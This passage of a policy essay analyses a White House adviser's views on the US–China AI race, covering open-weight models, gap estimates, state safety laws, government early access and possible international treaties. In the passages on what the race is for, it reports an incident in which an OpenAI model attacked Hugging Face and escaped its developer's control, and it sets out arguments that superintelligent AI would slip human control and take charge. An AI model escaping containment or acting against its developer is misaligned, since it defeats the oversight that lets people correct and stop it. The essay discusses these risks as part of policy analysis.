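When Krishnan spoke to Quinn four days after Huang's post, he did not call for a ban on Chinese models. He wanted American models to replace them by being better. This fits his goal of winning the world market, because a ban at home would not stop customers in Jakarta or São Paulo from using Chinese models.

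No ban followed, and by mid-October the administration had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In November officials were considering a rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The rule would cover companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Two House committee chairmen were already investigating Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which had built one of its models on Kimi. One of the government's own websites also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

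### The cost of releasing weights

Mowshowitz objects to the goal of winning in open-weight models because a leading country that shares its models gives its rivals its best work for free, though sharing can make sense for a country that is behind. Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. In June 2026 the administration effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over security concerns. It could not have done that if Anthropic had published their weights, because copies would have remained on other people's computers.

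Krishnan did not address this objection with Quinn, but his view of the market suggests a reply. America is ahead in closed models and roughly level or behind in open ones. If an American company releases a model about as good as Kimi K3, Chinese developers learn little from it, and customers who want an open-weight model no longer need a Chinese one. The companies with the best models can still keep them closed.

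That works if America only wants to draw level. To win clearly, an American company would have to release an open-weight model better than any Chinese one, and Chinese developers would then get whatever made it better. There is little room for such a release, because the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Publishing weights also makes some protections useless. Anthropic introduced safeguards in October to stop customers from extracting its models' reasoning for distillation, but a developer can't enforce such limits on a model that people run themselves.

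Ramaswamy and Perault answer the safety part of the objection by asking what an open-weight model adds to the danger that closed models already pose. They cite a Biden-era Commerce Department review that recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them. That position was reasonable in 2024, but it is harder to rely on now that Anthropic has built a model as good at hacking as Mythos. But if Chinese developers trail by about seven months in hacking too, one of them could match Mythos around the end of 2026. American restraint would not prevent that, though it might keep it from happening sooner.

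### The gap in late 2026

Recent estimates of the gap look contradictory, partly because they use different units. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026 (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). In October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3%, which it called the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

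| Estimate | Comparison | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 and the American frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Stanford, in Business Today | Top Chinese and top American models | March 2026 | 2.7% |
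| China Daily | Top Chinese and top American models | October 2026 | About 3% |

The Stanford figure from March was already below China Daily's supposed record, so the two probably come from different measures. Percentages also make the gap sound smaller than it is. Epoch AI's four-month gap between open and closed models is 8 points on an index where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scores about 152. That is only about 5%, but similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

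*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that even estimates of China's lag in months depend on the method. Suppose a Chinese model scores 100 in July, and the best American models scored 97 in January and 104 in April. The lag is six months if measured from the American model it beats, and three months if measured from the one that beats it. Fitting a smooth curve through each country's results gives a figure between the two.

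Most of these estimates fit a lead of roughly four to eight months, so Krishnan was right in July to call it small. The lead may now be growing. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

Some of China's progress also depends on America's. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they gain through smuggled chips, distillation and other American help. They focus especially on distillation because it may contribute a lot and American companies can act against it. If they are right, copying partly explains Krishnan's discovery that developers can build open-weight models so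 close to the frontier. Stopping the copying might then widen America's lead in capability more than releasing American weights would, even if the released weights won more customers.

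## The conflict with calls for caution and international agreement

When America's lead is only a few months, almost anything that slows its laboratories can seem to help China. Krishnan reasons this way about state AI laws, licensing and international bodies. Many of his opponents are safety advocates, who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that its development needs more caution, rules or international agreement. Some of them want America ahead of China as much as he does, but they disagree with him about what the country is racing towards and how far caution would set it back.

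### What the race is for

In June 2025 Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works on AI policy, told a House committee that America is in two races with China. One is commercial. Like Krishnan, Beall said America should deregulate, build, and get its AI stack to allies before they have to choose China's. The other is a race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Beall said nobody could win that race, only survive it. He wanted America to compete as hard as it could commercially while holding narrow talks with Beijing about superintelligence, which might lead to a treaty.

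Mowshowitz thinks the race to superintelligence is the one that matters, and that AI itself could win it. Companies would be building minds smarter and faster than people, which anyone could copy and give goals. He sees no good reason to expect such minds to stay under human control. If he is right, rushing to build them first wouldn't help America, because the AIs would end up in charge.

In August 2025, Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI, citing GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that month to widespread disappointment. Mowshowitz and others replied that GPT-5 roughly matched the existing trend. It seemed a small step because OpenAI had released several models since GPT-4 and had designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run. OpenAI also had a stronger, unreleased model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Even Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic who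 also thought GPT-5 had deflated the hype, expected AGI in roughly 8 to 15 years.

Mowshowitz granted that Krishnan had a reasonable case if "imminent" meant within six months or a year, and on that reading Krishnan was right. But Krishnan was helping to make policy on data centres and chip exports, whose effects last much longer than a year, and over a longer period the evidence has gone against him.

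Some of that evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) updated its tasks in January 2026 and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so the model Krishnan cited was better than it had seemed. By November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, with the figure doubling about every 3.6 months. A 27-hour horizon does not mean a model can replace an engineer. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole rather than scored automatically.

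Forecasters have moved in the same direction. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had brought forward his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. He means the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's November update went much further, reporting a unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its members have expected powerful AI soon for years, so their forecast alone is limited evidence. But a METR researcher, writing in Planned Obsolescence (2026), also found that forecasts made in January felt much too conservative a month later.

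Krishnan's outlook had become more urgent by July 2026, but the closest he came to discussing AGI with Quinn was his account of the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face. He called it "maybe one of the first ever model escapes containment issues". The incident is a small version of what Beall and Mowshowitz fear. Krishnan concluded that America needs better open-weight models. But an American company lost control of its own model with no Chinese involvement, and a bigger lead over China would not have prevented that.

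Krishnan's general reply is that the best way to handle AI's risks is more technology and innovation. This is convincing for software flaws, since a better model can find and repair more of them, but much less so for a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because greater capability also makes such a model harder to contain.

### State laws and the cost of safety rules

Krishnan opposes state AI laws because he thinks large states end up setting the rules for everyone. A start-up would need lawyers to launch a model under 50 different sets of rules, and most would follow California's or New York's. He told Quinn that he had already seen the result in Europe, where he could not use Meta's Muse Spark model last summer because Meta had found launching there too complicated.

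His main example was SB 1047, the California safety bill his old firm had campaigned against. He said it "essentially tried to ban open source across the country" and would have made chief executives personally criminally liable for what happened with their models.

Neither claim accurately describes the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, and to expensive modifications of them. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. They would also have needed to be able to shut down the copies they controlled, but not copies on other people's computers. The bill did not prohibit publishing a model's weights. It would have been enforced through civil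 suits, mainly by the state's attorney general. An early version required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which would have punished lying to the regulator, not harm done by a model. Legislators removed that criminal penalty in August 2024.

Krishnan could have defended the weaker claim that legal risk could discourage open-weight development without banning it. A company that publishes weights can't stop others from removing the safeguards, so the threat of a lawsuit after a disaster might have persuaded Meta's lawyers to keep its largest models closed.

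The administration has tried to override state laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission followed in July 2026 with a draft statement that federal rules could implicitly override laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. Pressure may still work where legal authority is doubtful. Colorado replaced its act with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on suits against it by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

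Congress can override state AI laws, but it may not do so in the way Krishnan hopes. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, produced a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. But on 19 November Trahan called for the federal rules to be a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Democrats take over the House in January, which makes her version more likely.

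A federal floor would give Krishnan a national law but would not serve his purpose in seeking one, since California and New York could still set tougher rules for the whole country. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, likewise expects differing state laws to remain in place after the midterms, though a federal standard may be added to them.

All of this matters to the race only if the rules are expensive. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to estimate their cost. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, which mainly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already do similar tests, had annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million, and he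 allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. That is at most a tenth of one per cent of the cost of a next-generation training run, which would be at least $25 billion.

People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the real figure closer to 1%. He added another 1% for rules safety advocates were likely to ask for next, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are. America had roughly ten times China's computing power at the time. If safety rules used 2% of America's computing power, its advantage would fall from tenfold to 9.8-fold.

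For comparison, Alexander used projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would reduce that to 10 times, and large legal exports of good chips would reduce it to about 1.7 times. Alexander wondered why so many people who warn that safety rules will make America lose the race also support selling chips to China. That question is awkward for Krishnan, who defended sales of the H20 chip.

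The weak part of the calculation is its treatment of delay. Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average, so a rule that held back every American model for a month would use up about a seventh of the lead. Alexander's 1% includes some delay, but not that much. But a lab can train its next model while it waits to release the last one, and a wait before public release need not slow its own researchers. The true effect is probably larger than 2%, but it would have to be many times larger to matter as much as chip exports.

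Alexander also agrees with Krishnan about one kind of law. Colorado's original act required schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI for decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. Such a rule applies to thousands of small users rather than a few rich developers, and it slows the adoption of AI, where Alexander thinks China has its best chance of winning. Krishnan's case would have been stronger if he had used Colorado's law as his main example instead of SB 1047.

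Some safety rules might help America compete. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and good protection helps stop Chinese spies from stealing models as well as preventing dangerous models from escaping. Alexander suggests that modest rules could also prevent a small disaster that would frighten Congress into passing much stricter ones.

### Early access for the government

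Krishnan accepts one exception to letting companies release what they like. He wants defenders to get a head start with models that are unusually good at hacking. But he does not want companies to need permission to release a model. "There will not be an FDA for AI," he told the *Financial Times* on 3 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*.

Krishnan cited nuclear power to Quinn as another warning, claiming that regulators had not approved a single reactor in more than thirty years before Trump returned to office. In fact, they approved two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012. Approvals were still rare and slow, which is enough to support his comparison.

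The policy he described is in an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It works in three steps:

1. Security agencies develop a classified test of how good a model is at hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered".
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
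3. The developer and the government together choose which partners get it early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and others in the industry (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Krishnan understates even this version when he describes a head start of "maybe a few days". The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer.

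Ten days after signing, the administration used a much stronger tool, export controls. The Commerce Department barred every foreign national from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had no practical way to sort users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. In a public statement quoted in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the government's letter had arrived at 5:21 that afternoon without specific details of the security concern. The administration later also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach was untenable, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

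When Quinn asked whether the government could block a release, Krishnan called the question "theoretical and moot" because, he said, the laboratories and the government work well together and want the same thing. The government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models less than seven weeks earlier.

In principle, Krishnan's exception fits the rest of his case, because giving defenders a short head start sacrifices little market share and protects the systems he worries about. But the administration applied it poorly. Anthropic received an order one Friday afternoon with no detailed explanation, whereas a company seeking a licence knows what it must show and to whom. Krishnan is right that licensing can be slow, but companies can plan more easily under a clear rule with a deadline than under a government that can stop a release without published criteria.

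The order also conflicted with his promise to allies. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) noted that it applied to citizens of allied nations too. The ambassadors in Paris had complained about the same kind of distinction.

The exception also weakens his argument against other safety rules. If American companies can wait up to 30 days for a test of hacking ability without losing to China, they can probably wait for a biological weapons test in the same month. Krishnan seems open to that, since he told Quinn that early access concerned cyber "and, you know, other capabilities". The law firm Skadden thinks the voluntary scheme could become a foundation for more substantial oversight (Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026)).

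### Agreement between countries

Krishnan is most hostile to calls for caution from abroad. He associates the phrase "international bodies" with the European Union's privacy rules, which led to cookie banners across much of the world. He told Quinn it would be a mistake to hand the country's lead to "a bunch of bureaucrats" far away who don't have America's interests at heart. This is also the administration's position. In September 2025 Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

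Krishnan made an exception for a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a new body to test frontier models. Quinn had presented it as international regulation, but Krishnan said Quinn had misread it and called it "a wonderful proposal". He compared the body to the film industry's association, which rates Hollywood films so that the government doesn't have to.

Krishnan was right to correct Quinn on where the proposed body would be based. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes an American institution, funded mostly by industry, that companies would at first use voluntarily. But the film comparison leaves out most of what makes the proposal strong. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) explains that Hassabis's model is FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision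 of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The new body would have federal oversight and independent experts on its board, and it would test models with federal agencies and the national laboratories.

Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the United States. Unlike a film rating, which studios can choose to go without, a pass would effectively be a licence, and Krishnan had said that the Trump administration would never create one. The requirement could also apply to foreign and open-weight models, so the body could keep a future model like Kimi out of the American market.

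Hassabis would go further and let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough. He also hopes it will become the starting point for shared international standards. Krishnan may support only the voluntary stage. He told Quinn that allies with good AI companies should be involved, so he accepts some cooperation but opposes arrangements that America doesn't control.

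Krishnan would find China's proposal much harder to accept. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing wanted to base in Shanghai, and Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. Krishnan's suspicion is reasonable here, because the host would have considerable influence over the organization's standards, and much of the organization's stated purpose is to spread AI to poorer countries, the market he wants America to win. But rejecting it would leave open whether to make the kind of deal Beall has in mind, which is limited to superintelligence and involves only two governments and no global regulator.

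Such a deal requires the Chinese government to take the danger seriously. Alexander thought in 2025 that Chinese leaders mostly did not believe in superintelligence, but there is now some evidence that this is changing. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The essay does not commit the government to negotiate, and a government that wanted to slow America down might publish the same warning. Still, the party is careful about what appears in Qiushi, and it did not need to frighten its own officials just to influence Washington.

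The two governments have talked about AI before, with modest results. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was easy to make because neither side wanted to hand that decision to AI, and it included no way to verify compliance.

Verifying a limit on frontier training would be difficult but not hopeless. Training the largest models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. The data centres that house them use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide from satellites. Governments could therefore declare their large data centres, admit inspectors, and track where the chips go. Alexander notes that safety advocates already want chips tagged so that governments can monitor their location and use, and that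 the tags would also help America stop smuggling to China.

The strongest objection is that inspectors would need to know both where the chips were and what they were doing. A data centre that answers customers' requests can also train a model, and telling the two uses apart might expose commercial and military secrets. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, so a limit that works one year may be too loose the next. Countries would also be strongly tempted to cheat if the prize were superintelligence. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

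Nuclear arms control is a more encouraging precedent. Quinn pointed out that the scientists who wanted international control of the atom after 1945 never got it. But Washington and Moscow later agreed to limit and inspect each other's missiles without trusting each other, because each could check and each feared the alternative. An AI deal would have a similar foundation if both governments came to believe that neither could control a superintelligence, because a country that cheated would then be endangering itself. If either government thought it could control one, it would have a strong reason to cheat.

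Whether a deal would hand over America's lead, as Krishnan objects, depends on its terms. China could catch up in months if America paused alone, but America would stay ahead for as long as a pause by both countries held. A joint pause would suit America better than China, so China might refuse or ask for something in return, such as more chips.

Krishnan's programme would affect how well anyone could enforce an international agreement. A treaty would need much the same checks on chips and remote access as the UAE deal, and governments could apply those checks most easily if the world ran on American chips. China's turn to Huawei makes enforcement harder, because Washington could not build its own tracking into Chinese chips and would have to rely on the inspections Beijing allowed.
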